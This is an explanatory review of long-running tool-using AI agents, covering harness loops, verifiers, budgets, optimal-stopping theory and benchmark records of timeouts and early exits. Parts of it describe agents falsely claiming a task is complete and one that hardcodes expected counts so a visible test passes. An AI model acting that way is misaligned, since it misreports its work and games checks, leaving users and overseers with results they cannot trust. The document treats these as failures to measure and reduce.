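# Long-running tool-using AI agents: why they stop too early or run on without end

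## What a run is and the ways it can end

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as a command line and reading the results. Companies and researchers use agents to repair software, analyse data and reproduce experiments, and a single attempt can last for hours. At every turn the agent either acts again or stops, and agents often make the wrong choice. Some declare a task finished while part of it is still broken. Others repeat themselves, or keep working until they reach a limit on time or money.

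The usual design is a loop of reasoning and acting, introduced in 2022 as ReAct. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls it the most common architecture in agent frameworks. Trouble with stopping appeared as soon as the design became popular. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in such a loop in the spring of 2023, quickly became known for repeating the same steps.

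### The loop, step by step

In an invented example, a Python script is meant to count the errors per hour in a folder of web server logs and write the counts to a table, but it crashes. The agent is told to repair the script so that it handles every file in the folder, including the old logs that the server compresses each night. The agent can see and run one test, which uses a single uncompressed log. Hidden tests determine the score, and one of them uses a compressed log.

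A run is one attempt at the task, from the instruction to the end. It begins when the harness, the software around the model, sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a request to run the visible test, the harness executes the command in the sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the logs and the script. It then adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back to the model, which can now read that the script failed because it could not parse a date. A turn is one pass through this loop. On the next turn the agent might open the script, and on the turn after that, edit it and run the test again.

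Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives a very similar example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Claude runs a test suite, sees three failures, reads two files, makes an edit, reruns the tests, and then writes one sentence saying that they pass. That sentence also ends the run, because the loop stops at the first reply without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule for OpenAI's coding agent, though it uses "turn" for the whole exchange between a user's message and the final reply. The final reply may also be a question, so a run can end because the agent needs more information from the user.

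Other harnesses require the agent to signal explicitly that it is finished. UK AISI gives the agent a "submit" tool for this, because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. A harness that ends the run when a tool call is missing would treat that mistake as a decision to stop.

The history grows with every turn, so each new turn requires more computation. If each turn adds *m* tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the harness resends everything, *n* turns send about *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. At 500 tokens a turn, ten turns send 27,500 tokens and 240 turns send about 14.5 million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, as Bolin explains. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose specific instructions from early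 in the conversation. In the log task, the summary could omit the clause about compressed files, and the agent would then have no reason to keep working once the visible test passes.

### Harness, sandbox, verifier and budget

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness broadly, as the system that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how to recover from failures and when execution may stop. The agent's commands execute in a sandbox, and their effects last. The sandbox is usually a container, a packaged set of files and programs that runs apart from the host machine. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 terminal tasks for training agents. They keep one shell session open for the whole run, so a file written on turn 2 is still there on turn 10.

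The verifier is a program that scores the end state, meaning the files, services and data in the sandbox when the run ends. In Harbor, a framework that several terminal benchmarks use, each task comes with a test script that must write a numerical reward to a file. Hugging Face offers a training library that starts a fresh sandbox for each Harbor run, executes the tool calls inside it and runs the verifier once, afterwards. Such a score doesn't depend on what the agent says it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write "Your flight has been booked" although the database contains no reservation.

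Hidden tests need care to be fair. Anthropic says the task description should make clear everything a grader checks, and mentions tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. The compressed log meets this standard because the instruction mentions compressed files. Real benchmarks have harsher hidden tests. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the reward on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values, injected noise or data inside two layers of encoding, so an agent gains little by making only the public examples pass.

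A budget can cap a run's clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or cost, all of which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers. The choice among them matters. Working time excludes waits for a busy model server, and a message cap counts tool results as well as replies, so 30 messages allow only about 15 turns. Without an effective cap, a run may never end, and Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found 47 agent projects whose code allows this.

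"Long-horizon" has no fixed threshold, but the benchmarks give a sense of scale. Li and colleagues tested 17 models on 46 tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. The average run took 239 turns (called "episodes" in the paper), 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. The average time is so close to the limit that it probably reflects the limit more than the natural length of the work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor benchmark, which has 77 tasks and allows three hours. The average there was 262.5 model calls and 27.3 million tokens per task. Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents on much shorter runs, with at most 16 turns and 16,000 tokens, and the log task is closer to that length.

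### Four runs at the log script

Suppose that four agents all begin by running the visible test, reading the script and repairing the date format that caused the crash.

One of them sees the visible test pass and rereads the instruction. It compresses a copy of the log, runs the script on it, and gets an error. It adds a few lines that open compressed files, reruns both checks, and declares the task finished. The hidden tests pass, so this is a correct finish, although the agent never saw those tests and had to judge completion from a check it invented.

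Another agent stops as soon as the visible test passes and reports that the script now handles all the logs, but the hidden test with the compressed file fails. This ending is hard to prevent from inside the run because nothing on the screen contradicts the agent's claim. Li and colleagues observe that once the obvious public errors are gone, an agent has to search for defects that no visible signal reveals.

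A third agent decides it needs an extra package to read compressed files, although Python's standard library can open them. The installation fails because the sandbox has no internet connection. The agent then enters a repetition loop, issuing the same command again, then again with a different option, until the turn cap ends the run.

The remaining agent is slow and careful. It has written a script that handles uncompressed logs and is halfway through adding support for compressed ones when time runs out, so the verifier gets a half-edited script that no longer starts. Ten more minutes might have been enough to finish. The result is worse than it was fifteen minutes earlier, when the script still handled uncompressed logs.

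If a run's record contains only "limit reached", a reader can't tell whether the agent was stuck on its installation command or just needed ten more minutes. A run can involve repetition, a timeout or both, because repetition is what the agent was doing and a timeout is how the run ended. When Gandhi and colleagues sorted their best model's failures, 30 tasks showed repetition and 20 ran out of turns, with 11 in both groups.

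### Who ended the run, and whether the work passes

The agent, a limit or an error can end a run, and in each case the end state may pass or fail.

| What ended the run | End state passes | End state fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Correct finish; cut corner that the verifier misses | False completion claim; giving up; honest report of failure; cut corner that the verifier catches |
| A limit | Finished job that the agent keeps rechecking; finished job with no turn left for a closing message | Repetition loop; timeout in the middle of useful work |
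| An error | Crash after the repair was complete | Crash before the repair was complete |

A run can hit a limit and still pass. In Anthropic's four-turn example, the tests pass on the third turn and the fourth adds only a closing sentence. A cap of three turns would end that run with an error result and no final message, even though the work is complete. UK AISI's software scores runs that hit a limit, so a run like this could still pass, though its developers note that the score is nearly always "incorrect".

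Rechecking produces the same combination more slowly. Suppose the log script is right by turn 9. The agent reruns the tests, rereads the script, counts a few errors by hand, tidies the table and runs the tests again until it reaches the cap. It earns full marks but wastes most of its budget, and each unnecessary edit could break something. If one does, a verifier that runs only at the end would record a failure and miss the earlier success. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, a verifier checks the work every 30 minutes, which can expose such reversals.

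Errors need their own row because they are weak evidence of the agent's judgement. Anthropic returns different error results for the turn cap, the spending cap and a failure during execution. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a harness for agents that write computer-checked proofs. If a login error occurs before the model has done any paid work, the harness leaves the task open and gives it no verdict.

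### Different ways of stopping too soon

In an early stop, the agent ends the run with budget left and the task unfinished. Pass-or-fail scoring gives every such run a zero, although the mistakes that cause these runs to fail are quite different.

An agent that gives up on the log script after the failed installation may correctly judge that the work is incomplete. It misjudges what further work would achieve, since a few more turns would have led to the standard library. The agent that announced success was wrong about the current state of the script. A third agent might cut a corner by copying the expected counts into the script, so that the visible test passes whatever the log contains. This agent need not have misjudged anything, but it has not done the task, and whether it scores depends on how good the hidden tests are. Hidden tests are sometimes poor. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh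 and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 47 checks in its own released code that a worker could pass by deleting the thing being tested.

These differences affect what might help. A message telling the agent to continue could restart the one that gave up. The agent that treats the task as finished needs new information, such as the failing case, and the run with the copied counts needs a better verifier.

The cases are hard to tell apart from scores alone. Li and colleagues use partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the agent completes subtasks. They count an early exit at 0.75 or above as a "false finish" and exits at very low scores, such as the average of 0.11 for the model Kimi K2.6, as abandoned tasks. This is a reasonable first sorting, but a score does not measure what the agent believed. An agent that repaired only the date format could score low and sincerely report success, while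 another could stop at 0.9 knowing what was missing. The closing message would at least show what the agent claimed.

An honest report of failure also scores zero. But a user who is told that ordinary logs work and compressed ones still fail can act on that, whereas a user given a false claim will discover the problem later, probably at a worse time. Sometimes the task is impossible, and an honest report is the best ending available. For this reason, the proof-writing harness in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* treats suspected false statements separately from failed proofs. Anthropic adds that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

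### How the harness changes what an observer sees

A harness can accept the agent's stop, refuse it or test it. Harnesses commonly accept it; according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, a step in the dominant frameworks ends when the agent's own output indicates that it has finished. Anthropic's toolkit marks a run that ends without a limit or an error as a "success". The standard loop doesn't inspect the sandbox, so the label appears to mean only that the agent stopped by itself, and a run ending with the false claim about the log script would receive it too.

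If the agent writes a message without calling a tool, UK AISI's harness by default continues the run and asks the agent to proceed, or to submit if the task is complete. The harness can also score a submission and let the agent try again if the answer is wrong.

The three-hour benchmark tests every completion claim and resumes the run when the claim fails. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6-astra, their strongest model, first claimed completion after a median of 7 minutes, and claimed it 24 times on average in runs that it never solved. A harness that accepted the agent's first claim would have recorded those unsolved runs as early stops. In this benchmark, the agent keeps working after each rejected claim, so the same overconfidence can be recorded as a timeout. The agent also learns from each rejection that something is still wrong, which is information the agent with the log script never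 had.

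## Theory: when another step is worth taking

Two of the agents working on the log script saw the visible test pass, and only one of them checked further. Whether to keep checking work that looks finished depends on what another check might gain and how much effort it takes. The agent with the failing installation command had plainly unfinished work, and had to decide whether its current attempt deserved more time. The mathematics of both decisions is mostly simple and much older than language models. Statisticians developed it for problems such as when a proofreader should stop looking for errors, when a burglar should quit, and when someone selling an asset should accept an offer.

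### Checking work that looks finished

Let *p* be the agent's belief that its work would pass, *q* the chance that another check finds and fixes a fault if there is one, *V* the value of passing, and *c* the cost of the check in the same units as *V*. A check can only help if the work is faulty, which has probability 1 − *p*, and if it catches the fault. Another check therefore pays if

(1 − *p*)*qV* > *c*.

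If *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5, *V* = 100 and *c* = 3, the expected gain from a check is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 points, well above *c*, so the agent should check. If the check finds no fault, the agent should raise *p*. Out of 100 scripts like this one, 80 are sound and 20 faulty. The check catches 10 of the faulty ones and passes the other 90 scripts, so a script that passes is sound with probability 80/90, or 0.889. A second check catches 5 more, which leaves 80 sound scripts among 85.

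| Clean checks so far | Belief *p* | Expected gain of another check | Better choice at a cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 10.0 | Check |
| 1 | 0.889 | 5.6 | Check |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.9 | Stop |

The stopping point is *p* = 1 − *c*/(*qV*), which is 0.94 here. Each clean check halves the odds that the work is faulty, from 1:4 to 1:8 to 1:16. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a general version in which a check may also reject sound work. Each clean check then multiplies the odds of a fault by a fixed ratio, the chance that faulty work passes divided by the chance that sound work passes. If those two chances are equal, the odds don't change, so the agent learns nothing from checking.

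The same formula explains both stopping too early and running on without end. An agent that starts at *p* = 0.95 expects a gain of only 2.5 points from its first check and skips it, although a less confident agent would check the same script twice. An agent that starts at 0.8 but doesn't raise *p* after a clean result expects a gain of 10 points from every check, so it never stops. An agent that assigns no penalty to extra turns also keeps checking as long as it has any doubt.

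Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes on optimal stopping treat nearly the same problem. In the chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a proofreader pays for each reading and for each misprint left in the text. The proofreader stops when the expected number of misprints found by the next reading is no larger than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of a misprint. For a text with at most one misprint, this rule is the same as the checking formula.

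Both rules look only one step ahead. A one-step rule with correct inputs never runs on too long, because it continues only when the next step is worth taking by itself. But it can stop too soon. Ferguson gives a small example in which stopping now yields 1, stopping after one step yields 0 and stopping after two steps yields 2. The one-step rule stops immediately and gets 1. Ferguson proves that the rule is optimal over a finite number of steps if the problem is "monotone", meaning that once the rule would stop, it would also stop at every later step. The worked example is monotone because clean checks only raise *p*.

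In real tasks, a step is often useful only because of the step that follows it. In the log script example, compressing a log takes one turn and reveals nothing. The fault appears on the next turn, when the agent runs the script on the compressed file. Suppose each turn costs 3 and the pair has an even chance of exposing and fixing a fault. At *p* = 0.8, the two turns cost 6 and have an expected gain of 10. An agent that looked only one turn ahead would see a cost of 3 and no gain, and would stop. To avoid this, it has to count the preparation and the test as one check.

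### What real checks are worth

Some of these quantities now have rough measurements. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They located the first complete solution in each run, rebuilt the sandbox as it stood then, and applied the official tests. The agents' own checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they found. Multiplying the two averages puts *q* at about 0.3 for a whole round of checking. When the checks found nothing wrong, only 52% of the solutions were correct.

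An agent in that position should put *p* near 0.5, not near 1. With *V* = 100 and *c* = 3 as before, a second round of the same quality would be worth about 15 points, more than enough to justify it. But the formula for repeated checks assumes they are independent, and an agent that overlooked compressed files while writing one test will probably overlook them in the next, so the second round is likely to be worth less. Rerunning the visible test on the log script has a *q* of zero for the fault that matters, however often the test passes.

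This may be why so much rechecking achieves so little. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) followed coding agents past the first time their own tests passed. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. With the simpler of the study's two harnesses, it then submitted its code unchanged in 80–87% of those runs. The model had reason to doubt its code, because the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs with a passing test. At *p* = 0.7, with the same *V* and *c*, a check is worth making if *q* is above 0.1. The checks probably fell short of that, because they seldom led to any change.

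A check can also do harm, which the formula has so far ignored. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model a loop in which a checker may reject sound work and the repair that follows may then break it. Let *α* be the chance that a repair turns faulty work into sound work, and *β* the chance that it ruins sound work. One more repair changes the probability of success by

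(1 − *p*)*α* − *pβ*,

which is positive only while *p* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). Beyond that point further repair makes the work worse on average, even if it costs nothing.

Even a small *β* matters, because by this stage most of the work is sound and can be damaged. Suppose each check in the worked example also has a 5% chance of leading the agent to break a good script. The first check is then worth 6 points instead of 10. After one clean result, the next check is worth less than 2 points, so the agent should stop there, one check earlier than before. Wu and colleagues measured *β* as high as 0.94 in some of their repair loops, meaning that nearly every repair to a sound answer spoiled it. *β* does much less harm if the agent keeps a copy of its last good version and can tell which version was good.

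### Continuing an unfinished attempt

Many long tasks have no single finishing point. An agent trying to make a program faster submits a version, receives a score and tries again, possibly for hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses when to end such a run. It defines the run's headroom as *g* = *R* − *B*, where *R* is a reference score that is reachable on the task and *B* is the best score so far.

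In each step the run either produces a new best score or does not, and each step costs *c*. When the run stops, its payoff is the best score minus the total cost of the steps. Zheng and colleagues make two assumptions about new bests:

- The probability of a new best, *π*, depends on how long the run has lasted and how long it has gone without improving. It never rises as either of these grows.
- The expected size of the improvement, *μ*(*g*), depends on headroom and never falls as headroom grows. A run that is far behind tends to gain more when it does improve.

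The expected gain from one more step is therefore *πμ*(*g*) − *c*. The step is worth taking when the headroom *g* is above the level at which this gain is zero. That level is higher for a stalled run than for one that has just improved, because a stalled run has a lower *π* and so needs a larger *μ*(*g*) to offset *c*.

By Proposition 1 in the paper, continuing is strictly better than stopping if headroom is above the threshold for the run's actual state. If headroom is at or below the threshold for a run that has just improved, stopping is optimal, however recent the last success. The proposition does not determine which choice is better when headroom is between the two thresholds. If stalling has no effect on *π*, the thresholds are equal and the one-step rule is always optimal.

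Suppose, in an invented case, that the probability of a new best is 0.10 per step after a recent gain and 0.06 after a stall. A new best improves the score by half the headroom, *g*, on average, and each step incurs a penalty of 1 point. For a run that has just improved, another step breaks even when 0.10 × *g*/2 = 1, so the threshold is 20 points of headroom. For a stalled run, it breaks even when 0.06 × *g*/2 = 1, so the threshold is about 33 points.

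Suppose a stalled run is 40 points behind the reference. Its next step is worth 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 points, which is enough to justify taking it, so the run should continue. Another run improved a moment ago and is only 10 points behind. It should stop, because its next step is worth only 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points. Someone watching the two score curves would be tempted to stop the stalled run and continue the one that just improved.

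The proof uses two facts: headroom never grows, because the best score never falls, and the probability of a new best never exceeds its value just after an improvement. So once a step would not be worth taking even just after an improvement, no later step is worth taking either. Above the higher threshold, another step is worth taking because even stopping right after it is better than stopping now.

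The band in the middle stays open because a new best ends the stall as well as adding points. Suppose that a stalled run is 33 points behind and that its next improvement is equally likely to be 3 points or 30. The next step is worth 0.99 points, slightly less than the points deducted for taking it. But if the improvement is only 3 points, the run will be 30 points behind with its probability of improving restored to 0.10, and the step after that will be worth 1.5 points. This possibility adds about 0.015 points to the value of continuing, just enough to make it worthwhile. Stalling can therefore matter in this region, though the amounts in this example are tiny.

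A common rule in machine learning, called "patience", is to stop after a fixed stretch without improvement. Zheng and colleagues derive a minimum loss for such a rule when it ends a run above the higher threshold. In the invented case, ending a stalled run loses at least 0.2 points if the run is 40 points behind and at least 1.4 points if it is 80 behind. The loss is greatest for the runs with the most left to gain. An agent that stops whenever it has handed in a piece of work makes the same mistake if it still has a lot of headroom.

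The result depends on assumptions that fit the recorded runs Zheng and colleagues examined but will not fit every task. An agent may spend its first hour building a tool that makes later improvements more likely, so *π* rises with time. A run may also be far behind because its whole approach is wrong, and then a large headroom does not mean that a large gain is likely. Finally, the payoff counts the best score ever reached, but in the log script task only the final state counted, so the slow agent got no credit for its earlier, better version. The proposition applies to such tasks only if the agent or the harness saves the best version.

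### Starting again

Instead of ending a run or continuing it, a harness can start afresh. Computer scientists have studied restarts since the 1990s, mainly for programs that search at random for the solution to a puzzle. *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) considers programs that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time to find it. Someone who knows the distribution of running times does best, on average, by cutting off every attempt after the same well-chosen time. Someone who doesn't know it can use the paper's fixed schedule of cutoffs (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on), which is slower than the best choice by at most a logarithmic factor.

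Restarts help most when a few runs take far longer than the rest. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) reports 10,000 runs of a randomised search program on a single puzzle. The puzzle was to complete a partly filled grid so that every symbol appeared exactly once in each row and column. Half of the runs succeeded after backtracking from a dead end at most once, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks.

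Distributions like this have "heavy tails". The chance that a run lasts longer than *x* shrinks only as a power of *x*, sometimes so slowly that the average running time is infinite. A long wait is then a sign of an unlucky start. If the program restarts with new random choices after one backtrack, each attempt succeeds about half the time, and the chance that twenty attempts in a row all fail is about one in a million. Gomes and colleagues report that restarts made some hard planning, scheduling and circuit problems up to a hundred times faster to solve. Restarting would gain nothing if the chance of success at each moment didn't depend on how long the program had been running.

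Restart theory applies fairly well to the agent that kept retrying its installation command, because a fresh run might go straight to Python's standard library. It applies less well to a run with graded attempts. The goal in restart theory is to reach a first success as quickly as possible. Any solution to the puzzle is as good as any other, the program knows when it has found one, and an abandoned attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. A graded run differs on each point. At 60 points out of a possible 100, it has files, measurements and half-tested ideas that took time to produce. The harness can keep the score of 60, but a fresh run starts from the original files and doesn't improve the result until it passes 60.

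When the aim is to maximize the best score minus the cost of getting it, a closer classical model is Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Each box costs something to open and holds a random reward, and the player keeps only the best reward found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the model to repeated answers from one language model. If all the boxes are alike, the player should stop once the best reward reaches the level at which the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 and a cost of 2 per attempt, that level is 80. It doesn't depend on how many boxes the player has already opened, so a player whose best score is 79 after ten boxes should still open another.

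So this rule, too, depends on how high the best score is and not on the length of the dry spell. It still omits the important fact that an agent's run is a box the player can keep opening. Whether to give the next hour to an old run or a new one depends on what each would gain in that hour. Zheng and colleagues leave that choice out of their proposition and study it with recorded runs instead.

### Where the numbers come from

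All of these results need inputs that must come from elsewhere. An agent has no direct access to *p*, and the figures from Luo and colleagues suggest that a clean check is a poor substitute for it. The value of *q* depends on which fault is present, which the agent doesn't know. Whoever wants the work done has to decide *V*. Yang and colleagues define the worth of a run as the value of a solved task minus the cost of the computation, but they report success and cost separately and don't choose a single value for a solved task. An agent presumably acts on habits from training, including whatever its rewards taught it about stopping, rather than calculating any of this.

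Outside estimates of *α* and *β* are possible but require labelled data. Wu and colleagues use up to 300 examples of work before and after a repair, with each version labelled valid or invalid. They point out that the decision doesn't require exact values, only the correct sign for the gain from another repair. That helps when the gain is clearly positive or negative, but when the checker can barely distinguish sound work from faulty work, the estimates also become unreliable, and an error can change the decision from "stop" to "continue".

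The reference score poses a similar problem. For the controller built on their theory, Zheng and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the same task. This works for a benchmark that many models have attempted, but a company that gives an agent a new job has no such record. The choice of reference can decide whether a run continues. With the invented numbers above, a run stalled at 60 points should continue if the reference is 100 and stop if it is 70. If every earlier model missed the best approach, the reference may also be too low. A run that reaches it then appears to have no headroom, and the rule would end the run even though it might still improve.

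### Why a budget is still necessary

A harness can't avoid these estimates by working out in advance whether everything the agent starts will finish, because the agent can run any program in its sandbox. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting if it is "loops forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

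The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove that a particular loop ends, or find loops with no effective limit, as Hou and colleagues did. The theorem also has little to do with why agents recheck finished work or repeat a failing command.

A budget avoids the problem because it requires no prediction. If a counter starts at 240, drops by one each turn and ends the run at zero, the run cannot have more than 240 turns, whatever the model writes. But the counter does not limit how long a single turn lasts, so a command that hangs on turn 12 would keep the harness waiting indefinitely. Each command therefore needs its own time limit, as in the sandbox that Yang and colleagues used, or the harness needs a clock that can interrupt the whole run.

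## Records of finished runs: how they ended and whether the work was done

A budget guarantees that a run ends, but not that it ends at a sensible point. The clearest evidence of whether it did comes from records of finished runs. A benchmark usually keeps the agent's commands and messages, the time of the last turn and the verifier's score. Researchers can use these to count how many runs ran out of time and how many the agent ended itself, and to compare what the agent said it had done with what it did.

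### Endings under a 90-minute limit

Li and colleagues designed their first long benchmark, with 46 tasks and 17 models, to separate runs that nearly succeeded from runs that never got going. They divided each task into *n* subtasks. A grader inspects the sandbox at the end of the run, gives subtask *i* a score *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ᵢ, and computes the weighted average

*S* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

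The weights are equal by default, though some tasks give more weight to the final goal. A subtask can be a yes-or-no check, such as whether a service answers on the right port, or a graded one, such as how closely a reproduced measurement matches the original. If the log task had three equally weighted subtasks (dates, hourly counts and compressed files), the agent that missed the compressed logs would score 0.67. Doubling the weight of the compressed files would lower that to 0.5 for the same work, so a score depends partly on the designer's choices.

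A task counts as solved if the run scores at least 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 completed some of the work, often a good deal of it.

Li and colleagues then sorted 660 unsolved runs by what ended them. The time limit ended 518 (79%) while the agent was still working, the agent itself ended 124 (19%), and errors ended the remaining 18. This breakdown leaves out 72 runs, since 50 of the 782 runs succeeded and 732 did not. Grok 4.5 (the strongest model) and one of the two runners-up together left exactly 72 runs unsolved, so the breakdown probably covers only the other 15 models.

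Most of the runs that timed out were far from finished. Their average score ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model, so few resemble the slow agent in the log example, which needed only ten more minutes. But ninety runs ended with scores between 0.75 and 0.95, and most of these probably ran out of time, since few were early exits.

The 79% depends on how Li and colleagues set the difficulty of the tasks, so it isn't a general property of agents. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 minutes on each candidate task and adjusted the task until it was hard but still possible. Tasks that a model could finish comfortably in an hour were unlikely to remain after this process, so timeouts are common by design. The time limit also seems to have varied, because one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per run.

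Early exits differ a lot between models. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.51 on average when it stopped early, compared with 0.11 for the older Kimi K2.6. Only 14 early exits reached 0.75, the minimum for what Li and colleagues call a "false finish". Seven of these, each by a different model, came from a single task in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters with about 600 documents. The seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. Because their scores were so similar, the cause may lie in the task as much as in the models' judgement. The task may have a requirement that is easy to miss and produces no visible error.

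The threshold leaves out 110 of the 124 early exits. A run with a low score can still end with a confident claim of success, so the number of false completion claims could be much higher than 14.

### Three hours, with every claim tested

The successor benchmark, with 77 tasks and 15 models, makes early exits almost impossible because its harness resumes the run whenever a completion claim fails the verifier. About 800 of the roughly 950 unsolved runs used the full three hours. But unlike the earlier records, these show when each completion claim was made and whether it passed the verifier.

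Li and colleagues report that 92% of completion claims came from runs that never passed. Unsolved runs produce many claims each and solved runs few, so this figure is a poor measure of how often an agent is wrong when it says it has finished. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, with two claims on each, and made 20 claims on each of the 60 it failed, the unsolved runs would supply 1,200 of its 1,280 claims, or 94%.

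Agents also do not claim completion with the same confidence every time. Once the harness has rejected a claim and let the run continue, the agent can test a repair by claiming completion again. This check takes almost no effort, and by the formula for checking, an agent should use an effortless check whenever it has any doubt. MiniMax M3 averaged 58 claims per unsolved run, and it probably was not confident each time.

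The first claim is better evidence because the agent has not yet had a claim rejected. GPT-6 Astra made its first claim after a median of 7 minutes but took a median of 24 minutes to reach a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol made its first claim after a median of 8 minutes. These were the two strongest models, so early claims are compatible with good work if something tests them.

Four other models, including Hunyuan hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours before claiming anything. Part of that delay comes from slow computation, so the difference in caution between these models and Astra is real but smaller than the difference in waiting time. Hy4 averages 141 seconds per step, so it completes only about 38 steps in an hour and a half. Astra works faster and probably completes around ten steps in its 7 minutes.

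Model speed also affects timeouts. Agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond. Hy4 typically solved a task in 58 steps, ten fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could take fewer than 80 steps in three hours. Some of its timeouts may therefore be due more to slow computation than to a failure to judge when to stop.

### What the later hours bought

A timeout can cut off a run that is on its way to a solution. Under the longer limit, successful runs took a median of 57 minutes, with 42% of solutions coming after the first hour and 21% after the second. With a one-hour limit, all the solutions found after the first hour would have been recorded as unsolved runs, and hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth.

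Later solutions were expensive, however.

| Hour of the run | Share of spending | Share of solutions | Spending per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
| Second | 31% | 21% | – |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

Most of the increase comes from resending the growing history. If an agent takes the same number of turns each hour, the earlier formula for total tokens puts about 11%, 33% and 56% of its cost in the first, second and third hours, close to what Li and colleagues found. Their estimate ignores the discount for cached text, so the true difference between the hours is smaller.

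The totals also combine a very expensive model with many cheap ones. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $397 per task and accounts for about 55% of the study's spending, but it solved only two of its 36 completed tasks after the first hour. (The half-hourly checks count 36 solved tasks, while its final score counts 37.) Much of the third-hour spending thus went to a model that had little left to gain. The third hour was probably far better value for hy4, which costs under $4 per task and took a median of two hours per solution.

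As runs continued, scores rose more often than they fell. After the first hour, 181 runs improved by more than 0.05. Even among the runs that remained unsolved, every model's average score was higher at three hours than at one. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. These losses were concentrated in games and puzzles, where a later action can ruin a good position or overwrite a useful file.

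The commands in a run are a limited guide to how much work was done. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower, and runs with more editing tended to score higher. But among the roughly 800 runs that failed after three hours, these statistics didn't indicate which had made more progress. Repetition isn't always a bad sign, since it includes rerunning a test after each edit. In its first 40 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an earlier command half the time, compared with 28% for Astra, and it still came second.

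### Giving up and going in circles

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have also tried to label failures by reading the records. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), they sampled failed runs by two older models and gave each run one label. The sample had 31 runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

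| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repetition is large enough to take seriously even in such a small sample. It matches the researchers' observation in other records that later models more often changed their approach after an error. The rise in abandonment is less certain, since a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in twenty. o1 also solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, and it ran in a slightly different harness.

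"Abandoned" here covers both an agent that submits a nonsensical answer in the middle of its work and one that submits a plausible solution without checking it. The agent that declared the log script finished after the visible test and the agent that gave up on its package would both belong in this category.

Allowing only one label per run is also a problem when a run fails in more than one way. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and finally gave up. That run involved both repetition and abandonment, so someone counting failures has to decide which mattered more.

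Li and colleagues compare their results with those of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier benchmark of terminal tasks on which most runs end within 20 minutes. Its failure categories include execution errors, such as disobeying the specification, repeating steps or missing the condition for stopping, and verification errors, such as stopping prematurely, checking weakly or omitting a final check. Running on too long and stopping too soon therefore fall into different categories, though both are poor decisions about when to stop. Many failures on these short tasks were execution errors, whereas the usual failure on Li and colleagues' 90-minute tasks was running out of time after many individually correct steps.

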